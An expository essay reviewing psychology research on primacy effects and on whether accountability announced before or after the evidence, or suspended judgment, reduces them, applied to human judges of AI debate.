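# Reducing primacy effects by the timing of accountability and by suspended judgment

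## Primacy effects and how they are measured

A primacy effect is a tendency to give the earliest pieces of evidence more weight than the later ones. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s. It can affect anyone who takes in evidence piece by piece and then has to decide, such as an interviewer, a juror or the judge of a debate. Researchers have proposed several remedies. One is accountability, which means telling people before they see any evidence that they will have to justify their verdict to someone. Another is to ask them to suspend judgment until all the evidence is in. A third is to change when they respond, either with a rating after every item (a step-by-step response) or with a single rating at the end (an end-of-sequence response).

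Suppose a judge reads a debate between two AI systems about who stole a necklace. The first system accuses the gardener, the second accuses the cook, and the judge concludes that the gardener did it. If the system accusing the cook had gone first, with the same facts, the judge would have concluded that the cook did it.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) reports a pattern that looks like a primacy effect. Each of the 369 participants read one six-turn debate between language models about a detective story and then chose between two suspects. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the second case, the other 59% sided with the first speaker, so the first speaker won about 60% of the time whether or not it was right. The result is only suggestive,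 because each story was always presented in the same order. The true side opened in two of the four stories and the false side in the other two, so the gap may partly mean that two of the culprits were easier to spot.

Multi-round AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe it as a game in which two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each agent's training rewards it only for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as a matter for experiment. The 2018 version assumed that an honest debater could simulate a deterministic AI system for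 exponentially many steps, which limited its use. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which honesty can win with far fewer steps, and which also cover systems with some randomness in their behaviour. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

### Same items, opposite orders

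To test whether order matters, an experimenter shows the same items to two separate groups in opposite orders. The difference between the groups' final judgments is the order effect. It is a primacy effect if the judgments lean toward the items seen first, and a recency effect, which courtroom studies often find, if they lean toward the items seen last. The groups have to be separate because someone who has already judged the items cannot judge them again as if seeing them for the first time.

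A design like this cannot show whether order affected any single verdict. It can also miss order effects that cancel out, since a group in which half the judges overweight the beginning and half overweight the end will show no effect on average. Judges who are unaffected by order can still be inaccurate, as they would be if they decided by tossing a coin.

The best-known example is in Asch's *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946). He told college students that a list of traits belonged to one person, read it aloud twice with about five seconds between the words, and asked for a short sketch of the person. Thirty-four students heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another 24 heard the same words in reverse order. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described someone whose difficulties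 got in the way of his abilities. Students who heard the good traits first also tended to take "impulsive" and "critical" in a favourable sense, while the others took them as faults.

Another 24 students heard the list that began with "envious" and wrote their sketch, then did the same for the list that began with "intelligent". Fourteen said their impression had changed. Some of the ten who reported no change said they had waited for the whole list before making up their minds, an early and informal report of suspended judgment. This is weak evidence, because people may not know when they formed an impression, and these students had already heard all six words before the second list began.

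Asch relied mostly on the written sketches and ran no statistical tests, so the replications matter, but their record is easy to misread. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two with mixed results and one that failed. The failed one, *Forming Impressions of Personality* by Nauts and colleagues (2014), repeated three of the original experiments with 1,023 people. It tested the "primacy of warmth", the idea that a person's warmth counts for more than their competence. Here "primacy" means importance, not order. One of the mixed results, from Pavlović and Kaiser (2024), concerns Asch's first experiment, which changed "warm" to "cold" but kept the order of the list the same.

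*The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation* (Sullivan, 2019) reports five experiments that replicated the order effect, with 2,882 participants in all. Participants heard a short list of adjectives with the most positive one either first or last. They rated someone who is "fun, witty, and vicious" slightly better than someone who is "vicious, witty, and fun". This is much better evidence than the 1946 sketches that primacy exists, but the small effect is also a reason to doubt that primacy is as strong as those sketches make it look. It is unclear how far either result carries over to a long argument between two opponents, since a list of adjectives contains no replies.

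### Primacy and belief perseverance

Belief perseverance means holding on to a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, demonstrated it in two experiments, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters then gave them invented scores that showed they had done well or badly. Afterwards the experimenters explained that they had assigned success and failure at random before the task began, but the students' opinions of their own ability continued to reflect the false scores. In the second experiment, observers watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, and their opinions of the students persisted too. A longer debriefing, which described how such impressions outlast the evidence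 for them, generally corrected the students' mistaken views of themselves.

Something similar happens with memory. In *What happens after debriefing*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed people a film of a theft and then asked them questions that included false details, such as calling a grey jacket red. After an ordinary debriefing, some participants still gave the false details a week later. In a second study, a debriefing that named the false details eliminated the effect.

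Perseverance and primacy call for different corrections. When evidence is withdrawn, the belief should return to where it stood before. In a primacy experiment no evidence is withdrawn, so the first item is still good evidence and should get its full weight, but no more. There is nothing for a debriefing to correct, because the judge was never misinformed. Psychologists who tested accountability as a remedy blurred this distinction by calling a primacy effect the "perseverance of first impressions".

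### Why order should not matter

An order effect counts as an error only against some standard, and the usual one is Bayes' rule, which says how a probability should change as evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and two items of evidence E1 and E2, the rule gives

P(H | E1, E2) ∝ P(H) × P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H, E1).

The last two factors multiply to P(E1 and E2 | H), the probability of seeing both items if H is true. Taking E2 first splits this probability differently, so the final probability is the same.

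Suppose the gardener and the cook start out equally suspect. A muddy boot is four times as likely if the gardener is guilty, and a missing key is twice as likely if the cook is. Assume too that, once the culprit is given, neither clue makes the other more or less likely. If the boot comes first, the odds that the gardener rather than the cook is guilty rise to 4:1, and the key then lowers them to 2:1. If the key comes first, the odds fall to 1:2, and the boot then raises them to 2:1. Because the final odds are the same in either order, a difference in final judgments violates the rule, but a perfectly rational judge can still give different interim verdicts.

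Real speakers do not order their points at random, so the order itself can be evidence. A debater with a solid alibi will probably open with it, so if one opens with a vague remark about character, the judge may reasonably suspect that nothing better is coming. This adds a factor to the formula, P(order | H, E1, E2), the probability of that order given the hypothesis and the evidence. The factor cancels if the order is equally likely under every hypothesis, as it is when an experimenter assigns it. It may not cancel when a speaker chooses the order, and if it doesn't, a judge who responds to order is using evidence correctly.

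Primacy effects in the laboratory might arise because listeners assume that whoever made the list put the important things first. Sullivan tested this by telling some participants that a person had compiled the list and others that a computer had ordered it at random. If the assumption caused the effect, the effect should have been weaker for the computer's list. The experiments did not support that explanation, so primacy in judging lists of traits still counts as an error. A debater's choice of opening can still be informative, but only to the extent that the judge has reason to think debaters lead with their best material.

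A rebuttal raises a different problem, because it depends on what came before. Irving and colleagues give the example of two agents debating where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange makes no sense in reverse, because Bob's answer depends on Alice's objection. Letting Bob speak first would not simply reorder the same statements either, because he might open with something else, and Alice would then have something else to answer.

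Bayes' rule still holds here, but the standard experiment does not transfer directly, because two debates with different first speakers are different bodies of evidence and judges may reasonably reach different verdicts on them. A clean test needs parts that can be reordered without putting a reply before the argument it answers. It could use opening statements that the debaters write without seeing each other's. It could also use a finished transcript in which each side's opening appears first for half of the judges, provided that all the judges know who actually spoke first. The gap that Liu and colleagues found could therefore come from the judges, the stories, or some advantage that speaking first gives a debater, and their design cannot separate these causes.

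### Three explanations of primacy

The simplest explanation is that judges attend less closely to later items, whatever those items contain. This is plausible for a long transcript but less so for Sullivan's short lists of adjectives, and in the 1946 experiment the students heard all six words twice. If fading attention is the cause, a step-by-step response should help most, since a judge who must give a rating after each item has to look at each one. Pre-exposure accountability, announced before the evidence, could also help by giving the judge a reason to keep reading closely. The same announcement after the evidence would come too late to change how closely the judge read it.

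Asch himself favoured reinterpretation, in which the first words set a direction and the listener fits the later ones to it. He had some direct evidence that a trait's meaning changes with the traits around it. Students gave synonyms such as "fearless" and "helpful" for "strong" when it followed "kind, wise, honest", but "ruthless" and "overbearing" when it followed "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous". In another experiment he split the six-trait list in half, presented the halves as two different people, and then revealed that they were one. Of the 52 students who had formed an impression of each half separately, 32 had difficulty combining the halves, compared with 9 of 24 who had heard a single list from the start. Neither experiment reversed the order of the traits, though, and Nauts and colleagues note that psychologists have since found simpler explanations for his data.

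*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a version of this idea. A person starts undecided between two hypotheses and updates by Bayes' rule, but sometimes misreads a signal against the currently favoured hypothesis as a signal for it. Suppose, for illustration, that signals are right 70% of the time and that the person misreads 30% of those against the favoured hypothesis. One signal for A and one for B should leave belief in A at 50%. But someone who gets the A signal first leans toward A and has a 30% chance of misreading the B signal as a second A signal, which raises belief in A to 84%. Averaged over many people, belief in A is about 60% when its signal arrives first and 40% when it arrives last. If the misreading is severe enough, a person can become almost certain of the wrong hypothesis even after an unlimited number of signals.

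Suspending judgment should reduce reinterpretation, because judges who have not yet formed a view have no reason to read later evidence as supporting it. By the same reasoning, a step-by-step response looks risky, because it asks judges for an opinion before they have seen all the evidence. Pre-exposure accountability would help if it made judges more willing to revise their first view, but post-exposure accountability would come after they had already misread the evidence. People may not be able to suspend judgment when told to, however. Asch thought that people can no more prevent an impression from forming than they can avoid hearing a melody. If he was right, judges told to suspend judgment may still form impressions and simply not report them.

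The third explanation is early closure, in which the judge becomes convinced and stops taking in evidence. Rabin and Schrag distinguish this from misreading evidence, and point out that it can even be sensible if attention takes time or effort. They cite an experiment by Bruner and Potter, who brought blurred pictures slowly into focus. Fewer than a quarter of the people who started with a severe blur eventually identified the pictures, compared with more than half of those who started with a slight blur, although everyone ended with the same degree of focus. Early guesses seem to have interfered with recognition. Unlike fading attention, closure requires early evidence strong enough to convince the judge. Memory should also help distinguish closure from reinterpretation, because a judge who has stopped taking in evidence should remember the last items poorly, whereas one who reinterprets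 them may remember them well but describe them wrongly.

The holiday debate shows how deciding early can mislead a judge, since Bali looks like the right choice after the second statement and Alaska does after the third. Irving and colleagues therefore let the debate continue after the judge feels able to decide. This provides more evidence but cannot make the judge use it. Suspended judgment would address early decisions, as would pre-exposure accountability if expecting to defend a verdict makes a judge demand more evidence before reaching one. Asking for a response only at the end of the sequence helps less than it appears to, because the judge may have decided at the second turn without saying so.

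## Accountability announced before or after the evidence

Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgment to someone else, gives people something to lose by settling on an answer too early. In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether it would stop people from leaning too heavily on the evidence they saw first. He found that it did when people knew about it before they saw the evidence, but those who learned of it only afterwards still showed a primacy effect.

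### How experimenters make people accountable

Laboratory experiments usually create accountability with a few sentences of instructions. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) gives the wording used in a study of 325 people, who were asked for their thoughts and opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. The experimenters told unaccountable participants that their answers were confidential and untraceable, and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. They told accountable participants the same, but added that they would later have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Some learned that this partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative, and others learned nothing about the partner's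 views.

Participants expected to talk with a fellow participant who had no obvious power over them, and they were told this before anyone had stated an opinion. The experimenters recorded their thoughts and opinions before the discussion was due, so any effect came from expecting the discussion rather than having it.

A judge paid for accuracy gains by being right, whereas an accountable judge gains by having an answer that the audience will accept. *The social context of accountability*, a study of job performance ratings, separated these incentives by having some raters expect feedback on how they justified their ratings and others expect a reward. The two incentives conflict when judges know what their audience thinks. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who expected to talk to a liberal or a conservative moved their stated opinions toward that person's, which an incentive for accuracy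 alone would give them no reason to do.

Being watched differs from being accountable because an observer may never ask for reasons. Judges who know that someone is watching may try to look attentive without preparing to defend their verdict. The 1989 instructions do not separate the two, since the accountable participants also expected a recording and a conversation, and the experimenters later asked them to sign their names, while the unaccountable participants faced none of these. If the two groups think differently, the cause could be the need to give reasons, the loss of anonymity, or both.

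Writing down reasons for oneself is easier to rule out as the cause. Everyone in the 1989 experiment listed their thoughts on each issue, including people who never expected to discuss them, so the writing alone cannot explain a difference between the accountable and unaccountable groups. For the same reason, asking a judge to keep private notes would not reproduce the treatment.

The researchers scored these lists for integrative complexity, a seven-point measure that recurs in Tetlock's work. People score higher when they recognise several sides of an issue, and higher still when they connect them. Someone who calls capital punishment barbaric and stops there scores 1. Someone who is drawn to the death penalty for some crimes but also fears executing an innocent person scores 3. Someone who explains how the answer depends on the viewpoint of victims or criminals, and then supports the penalty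 only under stated conditions, scores 5. A person can score high and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the scale measures only the structure of the reasoning.

Accountability led people to think in more complex ways only when they did not know their audience's views and had not yet committed to a position. Those who knew the audience's views could simply agree with them. Those who had already stated an opinion put their effort into defending it, which Tetlock and colleagues call "defensive bolstering". In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people must also respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

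Accountability can be announced late in two ways. Post-exposure accountability is announced after the evidence but before the verdict, so the judge has no stated verdict to defend. The other kind is announced after the decision, and Tetlock associated it most strongly with self-justification. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a chapter he published in 1985, reports that he suspected this second kind makes many biases worse. Of the two, the murder-trial experiment tested only post-exposure accountability, so it does not bear on that suspicion.

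### The murder-trial experiment

In the experiment Tetlock reported in *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), participants saw the evidence in a criminal case and then judged how likely it was that the defendant was guilty. Some saw the evidence against him first, and others saw the evidence in his favour first. Within each order, some participants never expected to justify their judgment, some learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to, and some learned this after seeing the evidence but before giving their judgment.

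People who did not expect to justify anything, and those who learned of their accountability only after the evidence, were more inclined to think the defendant guilty if they saw the incriminating evidence first. Tetlock found no effect of order among those who knew from the start. Psych Safety likewise reports that accountability changed how people used the evidence only when they knew of it beforehand.

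Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, report that accountability in this experiment both removed primacy and improved people's recall of the evidence. The better recall makes it less likely that accountable people merely gave more cautious ratings, because caution alone would not help them remember the evidence.

None of these later accounts gives the number of participants, the guilt ratings in the six groups or the recall scores, so they establish the direction of the result but not its size. Tetlock and Boettger write that accountability "eliminated" primacy, while Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, in a paper from the same year, write that it "reduced" it. The difference matters to someone choosing a remedy, and only the ratings could show which description is right.

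The ratings would also show how firmly the experiment supports its claim about timing. Let D be the order effect in one accountability condition, measured as

D = (average guilt rating with incriminating evidence first) − (average guilt rating with exonerating evidence first).

A positive D is a primacy effect. Results show that timing matters only if D after a late announcement differs from D after an early one by more than chance would produce. Finding that D is clearly above zero after a late announcement but not after an early one is not enough.

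For example, suppose each of the four groups has 20 people, and individual ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of each D, or how much it typically varies by chance, is then about 0.63. If D is 1.5 after the late announcement and 0.5 after the early one, the late figure is statistically significant and the early one is not. But the difference between them is 1.0, with a standard error of about 0.89, so chance could easily produce it. A test of timing needs twice as many people in each group to be as precise as a test of a single order effect.

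Courtroom studies often find recency effects, so not every trial summary will produce the primacy effect that accountability removed in the 1983 experiment. That experiment does not show how accountability would affect people who already give more weight to the last evidence they saw.

### Two other tasks in which timing mattered

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, made the same comparison of early and late announcements. They showed participants how real test-takers had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict those test-takers' answers to 16 more. Some participants expected to remain anonymous, some learned before seeing the first 16 answers that they would have to justify their predictions, and some learned this after seeing them.

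People who knew in advance that they would be held accountable formed more complex impressions of the test-takers than the other two groups did. They also made more accurate predictions, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Tetlock and Boettger report that the increase in complexity statistically accounted for both improvements. This is consistent with complex thinking causing the improvements, but the experiment varied accountability, not complexity, so another effect of accountability could have caused them.

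In this experiment, Tetlock and Kim could also check whether the judges' predictions were correct, because the test-takers had actually answered the remaining questions. Such a check is often impossible with a fictional or summarised trial. But they did not compare opposite orders of the same answers, so the experiment did not measure primacy. An accountable judge could have become more accurate by reading every answer more carefully while still giving the early ones too much weight.

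The other task concerns over-attribution, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character or opinions and overlook the pressure they were under. Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness*, describes the classic version, which Jones and Harris devised in 1967. Participants read an essay that argues for one side of an issue and learn that the writer was assigned that side. Although the essay is then weak evidence of the writer's real views, participants still tend to assume that the writer believes it.

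In 1985 Tetlock added accountability to this kind of task. Some participants learned before reading the essay that they would have to justify their impression of the writer, some learned this only after reading it, and some never expected to justify anything. The participants who knew beforehand made more allowance for the writer's lack of choice, while the other two groups made the usual error. This experiment does not measure primacy either, because participants read only one essay.

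Kruglanski nevertheless sees over-attribution and primacy as two forms of the same process, in which a person who wants a firm answer seizes on the first plausible explanation and then stops revising it. When someone reads an essay, the first explanation to come to mind is that the writer means it. He cites an experiment by Webster in which the instructions instead drew attention to pressure from the situation. People who wanted to be done with the task then relied too much on the situation, even when they had good reason to think that the writer held the view in the essay. This suggests that people favour whichever explanation occurs to them first, and do not simply have a fixed habit of attributing behaviour to character. If Kruglanski is right, the 1985 result lends some indirect support to the murder-trial result, but only by analogy, because an explanation that comes to mind first is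 not the same as evidence presented first.

More complex thinking does not necessarily mean less bias, either. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to make predictions, such as the grades of a student named Robert who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some of them also read irrelevant details, such as that Robert played tennis or racquetball several times a month. Such details should make no difference, but they make people's predictions less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Accountability made this effect stronger. Accountable participants used more of both the relevant and the irrelevant information, but were no better at telling which was which.

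In a primacy experiment this habit helps, because every item is relevant and the judge's error is to neglect some of them. It would help less with evidence that contains a lot of irrelevant material. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider research on when accountability reduces a bias, leaves it unchanged or amplifies it. The dilution experiment, which came from the same laboratory as the favourable results, is a clear case of amplification.

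### Fear of being judged wrong

In the same year as the murder-trial experiment, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) approached primacy from a different theory in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*. They proposed that people "freeze" on a judgment when they lose sight of plausible alternatives or conflicting evidence. Time pressure should make freezing more likely, because people benefit from answering quickly. Fear that others will evaluate the judgment and find it mistaken should make freezing less likely, because settling too soon becomes riskier.

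They ran three experiments with a total of 200 high school students and 144 female teacher trainees. One measured primacy in impressions of a person, one measured ethnic stereotyping, and one measured the tendency of numerical estimates to stay close to a starting figure. In the primacy experiment, some participants faced time pressure, some faced the fear of evaluation, some faced both, and some faced neither. Kruglanski reports that primacy grew with time pressure and shrank with accountability, as the theory predicted.

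Neither his account nor the paper's abstract specifies when participants learned that someone would evaluate them. They probably learned this before they received the information about the person, since the experiment aimed to test whether fear would stop them from settling on a judgment early, but that is an inference. Neither source mentions a group that learned of the evaluation late. The experiment therefore supports the claim that some form of accountability reduces primacy, but not the claim that accountability must come before the evidence.

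It is also unclear whether the effect comes from the need to give reasons or from the prospect of being wrong in front of others. Kruglanski describes the treatment as accountability and cites Tetlock for it, but the abstract refers to fear of evaluation and error. People can fear a bad mark without having to explain themselves, as they do on a multiple-choice test.

Further experiments suggest that concern about error can be enough to reduce primacy. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen, 1985) reports three. In two of them, a mistake might harm the person being judged rather than embarrass the judge, and primacy still fell. If that is correct, a judge who cares about the consequences of a verdict may resist primacy without expecting to justify the verdict to anyone. The third experiment used fear of evaluation, as the 1983 study had, and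 primacy was again lower when the fear was high.

Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, compared students who had just sat a long final examination with students who were not tired. The tired students showed more primacy in their impressions of a person, but this difference disappeared when the students were accountable. Both groups may still have shown primacy to a similar degree.

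Accountability may not offset time pressure the way it offsets tiredness. Kruglanski and Freund expected time pressure to matter more when fear of evaluation was high, perhaps because people with nothing to fear would settle early whether or not they were in a hurry. Tiredness, however, made less difference when people were accountable. Perhaps tired people can make an extra effort if they have a reason to, while people who run out of time cannot. If so, announcing accountability early would help less with a judge who must rush through the evidence than with one who is only tired.

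### The replication record

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 1983 timing result. Such a replication would need to present the same evidence in both orders and announce accountability before the evidence to some people, after it to others, and not at all to the rest. Each of the related experiments covers part of this design.

| Experiment | Compared early and late announcements? | Measured primacy? | Main result |
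|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's murder trial, 1983 | Yes | Yes | No order effect after an early announcement; primacy after a late one |
| Tetlock's essay task, 1985 | Yes | No | Less over-attribution after an early announcement only |
| Tetlock and Kim | Yes | No | More complex and accurate judgments after an early announcement only |
| Kruglanski and Freund | No such comparison reported | Yes | Less primacy with fear of evaluation |
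| Freund and colleagues | No such comparison reported | Yes | Less primacy when mistakes seemed costly |
| Webster and colleagues | No such comparison reported | Yes | Accountability removed the extra primacy due to fatigue |

Freund and colleagues call their experiments "constructive replications", meaning they tested the same idea with different methods. Success with different methods is good evidence that a result doesn't depend on one procedure. But they replicated the effect of fearing a mistake, not the effect of learning about accountability early, so their experiments don't substitute for repeating the murder-trial experiment.

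The evidence is therefore much stronger for accountability in general than for its timing. Two research groups, using different materials, found that accountability or something close to it reduced primacy. Only one experiment tested whether the timing of accountability affects primacy. The two other experiments that compared early and late announcements came from Tetlock's own laboratory and measured other things, but the late announcement failed in all three, which gives some support to the timing result. A new study should first reproduce the primacy effect among people who are not accountable, because otherwise it could not show that an announcement had removed the effect.

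### A judge who learns halfway through

The experiments compare people who learned of their accountability before seeing any evidence with people who learned of it after seeing all of it. In practice, people may learn of it partway through. For example, a supervisor might decide at the third turn of a six-turn debate that the judge will have to present the verdict to a panel.

The effect of announcing accountability halfway through is hard to predict. The judge has read three turns without expecting questions and will read the rest with more care. That might correct a tendency to neglect later turns, or it might overcorrect, giving the second half more weight than the first and turning a primacy effect into a recency effect. Or the judge may already lean toward one side and spend the second half looking for ways to defend that view, which would make primacy worse.

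Whether the judge has already stated an opinion probably matters. In the 1989 experiment, people who wrote down their thoughts after stating an opinion tended to defend it. A judge who gives an interim verdict before learning of the panel is in a similar position, except that the people in the experiment knew they were accountable before they stated their opinions. Because the judge did not expect to defend the verdict, it might be easier to abandon. Equally, learning of the panel might make the judge anxious to look consistent. Tetlock and colleagues mention an earlier study by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers with insecure jobs and a sceptical board put more money into a failing policy. Those decision-makers had a record of failure to explain, which a judge halfway through a debate does not yet have.

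The effect of announcing accountability midway also depends on how the evidence is arranged. In the murder-trial experiment the evidence came in two blocks, one for each side, so a judge told at the midpoint would have read the whole case against the defendant carelessly and the whole case for him carefully, or the reverse. In a debate with alternating turns, the judge has heard from both sides by the midpoint, so the change in attention affects them more equally. With a written transcript, a judge who learns late can reread the opening. None of the experiments shows whether people would do so, or whether they would reread mainly the parts that support their existing view.

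An experiment could settle much of this by announcing accountability at several points and measuring the order effect for each. It would need separate groups for judges who had and had not given an interim verdict. Otherwise it could not distinguish the effect of learning about accountability late from the effect of having already stated an opinion.

### A judge who expects questions from experience

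The other difficult case is a judge who has served before and expects questions because there were some last time. If the official announcement came after the evidence, its timing would make this post-exposure accountability, but the judge would have expected the questions from the start. The definition depends on when the expectation begins, not on when someone makes the announcement.

The unaccountable participants in the 1989 experiment were explicitly promised anonymity, and Tetlock and Kim gave theirs a similar assurance. Few people outside a laboratory have such a promise, and Tetlock and colleagues argue that people are somewhat accountable for nearly everything they do. An experienced judge may therefore start out closer to the early-announcement group than to the anonymous one, and an official warning would then add less than the experiments suggest. But a judge whose past questioning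 was perfunctory may have learned that nobody really checks, and a standard warning may also have little effect.

Experience can also make early accountability less effective, because after several rounds of questioning a judge may know what the questioners like to hear. In another of Tetlock's 1983 experiments, which Psych Safety summarises, people who knew their audience's political views moved toward those views and thought in no more complex a way than before. An experienced judge who knows the panel's leanings could do the same and appear well prepared. Tetlock took an interest in Alexander George's "multiple advocacy", a scheme for policy advice that guards against this problem. Advisers from different parts of an organisation argue opposing cases to leaders who keep their own views hidden. A panel that questions a judge could hide its views for the same reason.

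A judge who has repeatedly ruled for the more cautious debater may also feel obliged to explain a change of pattern, even when the new evidence calls for one. Tetlock told Government Executive that accountability helps only when people feel no pressure to justify what they have previously said or done. That condition is easier for a new judge to meet than for an experienced one. Changing the panel would not remove the record of past verdicts, but it could help if the new questioners could not see them. The experiments tested people new to the task, so they do not show whether early accountability works as well on the tenth case as on the first.

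## Why the timing might matter, and where the result stops

A late announcement is usually thought to fail because it comes after encoding, the process by which people turn what they read into memory. Early evidence gives judges a first impression, which affects how they understand and remember later evidence. Judges who expect to justify their verdict look for objections to that impression as they read, so they take in the later evidence more fairly. If they learn only afterwards that they must justify it, they may be just as self-critical, but they have to work from memories that the first impression has already slanted.

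Suppose a juror has read the case against a murder suspect and then reads that a neighbour saw him leave the building calmly. A juror who is already convinced of the suspect's guilt may see the calm as coldness, while one who is still looking for objections may take it as a sign that nothing had happened. If someone later asks the convinced juror for reasons, the juror will remember the suspect as cold, even after searching their memory carefully.

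### How early evidence affects later evidence

The best evidence that early items change the meaning of later ones comes from Asch's students, who took "critical" as a merit or a fault depending on the words around it. The murder trial experiment is less direct evidence. Tetlock and colleagues write that accountability made people in that experiment more willing to attend to all the evidence and to revise a first impression when something contradicted it. Greater attention alone could explain the timing result, even if first impressions never changed the meaning of later evidence.

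A later version of the experiment found a recency effect, the opposite of a primacy effect. Schillemans (2022), in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, replaced the murder with the bankruptcy of a semi-public organisation whose chief executive might have mismanaged it. Participants read 18 pieces of information, nine pointing to mismanagement and nine away from it, and could not take notes or turn back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100. Among 86 students and 77 regulatory professionals, those who read the incriminating items last gave the highest ratings.

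Schillemans suggests that a pause made the difference. The 1983 participants had two minutes to think about the case before recalling it, whereas his went straight on to their ratings. He cites Cushing and Ahlawat (1996), in *Mitigation of Recency Bias in Audit Judgment*, for the view that the last items stay in people's minds when they answer immediately. If he is right, slanted encoding cannot be the full explanation, because the pause comes after the reading. A first impression could still distort how people interpret the later items, but the distortion would show only once their fresh memories of those items had faded. However, the two experiments also used different cases and kinds of participants, and nobody seems to have varied the pause alone.

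### Self-criticism and self-defence

The evidence that accountability makes people self-critical is better. In the 1989 experiment, Tetlock and colleagues varied the audience people expected and when they wrote down their thoughts. Some participants listed their thoughts on the four policy issues and then rated the policies. Others rated the policies first, on scales they expected their discussion partner to see, and then listed their thoughts. The accountable people in both groups knew from the start that they would have to justify their opinions. The table gives the average complexity of their thoughts on the seven-point scale.

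| Expected audience | Thoughts written before stating an opinion | Thoughts written after stating an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, expecting to face someone of unknown views raised complexity by about half a point. The increase was statistically significant for three of the four issues, and the fourth, tuition, had a weaker trend in the same direction. Scores were still low, and even the most self-critical group scored well below the 3 given for seeing two sides of an issue.

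Tetlock and colleagues considered whether people facing an unknown audience might move to the middle of the rating scale to avoid an argument, rather than think harder. The averages show little sign of this. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant more liberal opinions, those facing an unknown audience averaged 4.68 and the unaccountable people averaged 4.80.

Schillemans found no such change in thinking when he ran his bankruptcy case with a third sample, 85 judges and other legal professionals. An early announcement had no significant effect on whether they connected their arguments or listed them separately. This is only mild evidence against the self-criticism explanation, because the measure had just two categories and the participants were writing to support a rating they also had to give. In the 1989 experiment, accountability did not make people's thoughts more complex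 once they had given their ratings.

Among people who stated their opinions first, expecting an unknown audience lowered the complexity of their thoughts from 1.64 to 1.39. This suggests a rival explanation of why timing matters, which is that people who have taken a position may use their preparation time to defend it. Their thoughts also agreed more closely with their opinions. The correlation between liberal thoughts and liberal opinions was 0.74 in this group, compared with 0.60 among people who wrote their thoughts first.

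Stating an opinion did not by itself simplify people's thinking. Unaccountable people thought in equally complex ways whether they gave their anonymous opinions before or after listing their thoughts. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had expected commitment alone to have an effect. People apparently became defensive only when they had taken a position and also had to justify it to someone.

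In the murder trial, then, a juror who learned of accountability late might already have leaned toward guilt and spent the remaining time building a case for it. But such jurors had not told anyone what they thought, so they did not risk looking inconsistent if they changed their minds, as the people who defended themselves in the 1989 experiment did after marking their opinions on a form. A private leaning might still be enough to make people defensive, but the 1989 experiment did not test this, because everyone in the relevant groups had written an opinion down.

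The murder-trial experiment varied when people learned they were accountable, and the 1989 experiment varied when people stated a view. A better test would vary both and present the same evidence in opposite orders.

If slanted memory is the problem, a late announcement of accountability should leave the order effect about as large as it is among people who are never accountable. If self-defence is the problem, the effect should be larger than that, particularly among people who have stated a view. Later accounts of the murder-trial study do not include the guilt ratings needed to tell which happened.

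Letting people reread the evidence after a late announcement would also help separate the two explanations. Rereading could correct a slanted memory, but it would do little to change the mind of someone preparing a defence.

### What accountable readers remember

The weakest part of the encoding argument is the claim that self-criticism changes what people store. Participants in the 1989 study wrote about familiar political issues and had no evidence to read, so their complexity scores are not evidence about encoding. The best support for the claim comes from memory tests. Accountable people remembered more of the murder trial. In Schillemans's third sample, people who expected to explain their judgment face to face to peers and professors also recalled more of the case correctly and made fewer mistakes.

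However, accountable people may remember more just because they read more slowly, not because they are more self-critical. Extra attention should improve memory for the evidence in general, whereas looking for objections should mainly improve memory for items that contradict the first impression. A count of all the items a person recalls cannot distinguish these two explanations.

Such a count also cannot show when the improvement occurred. People who expect questions may read the evidence no differently but search their memories harder when they write their answers. Schillemans did not include the right comparison, a group that learns that it is accountable only after reading and so has the same reason to try hard at the memory test.

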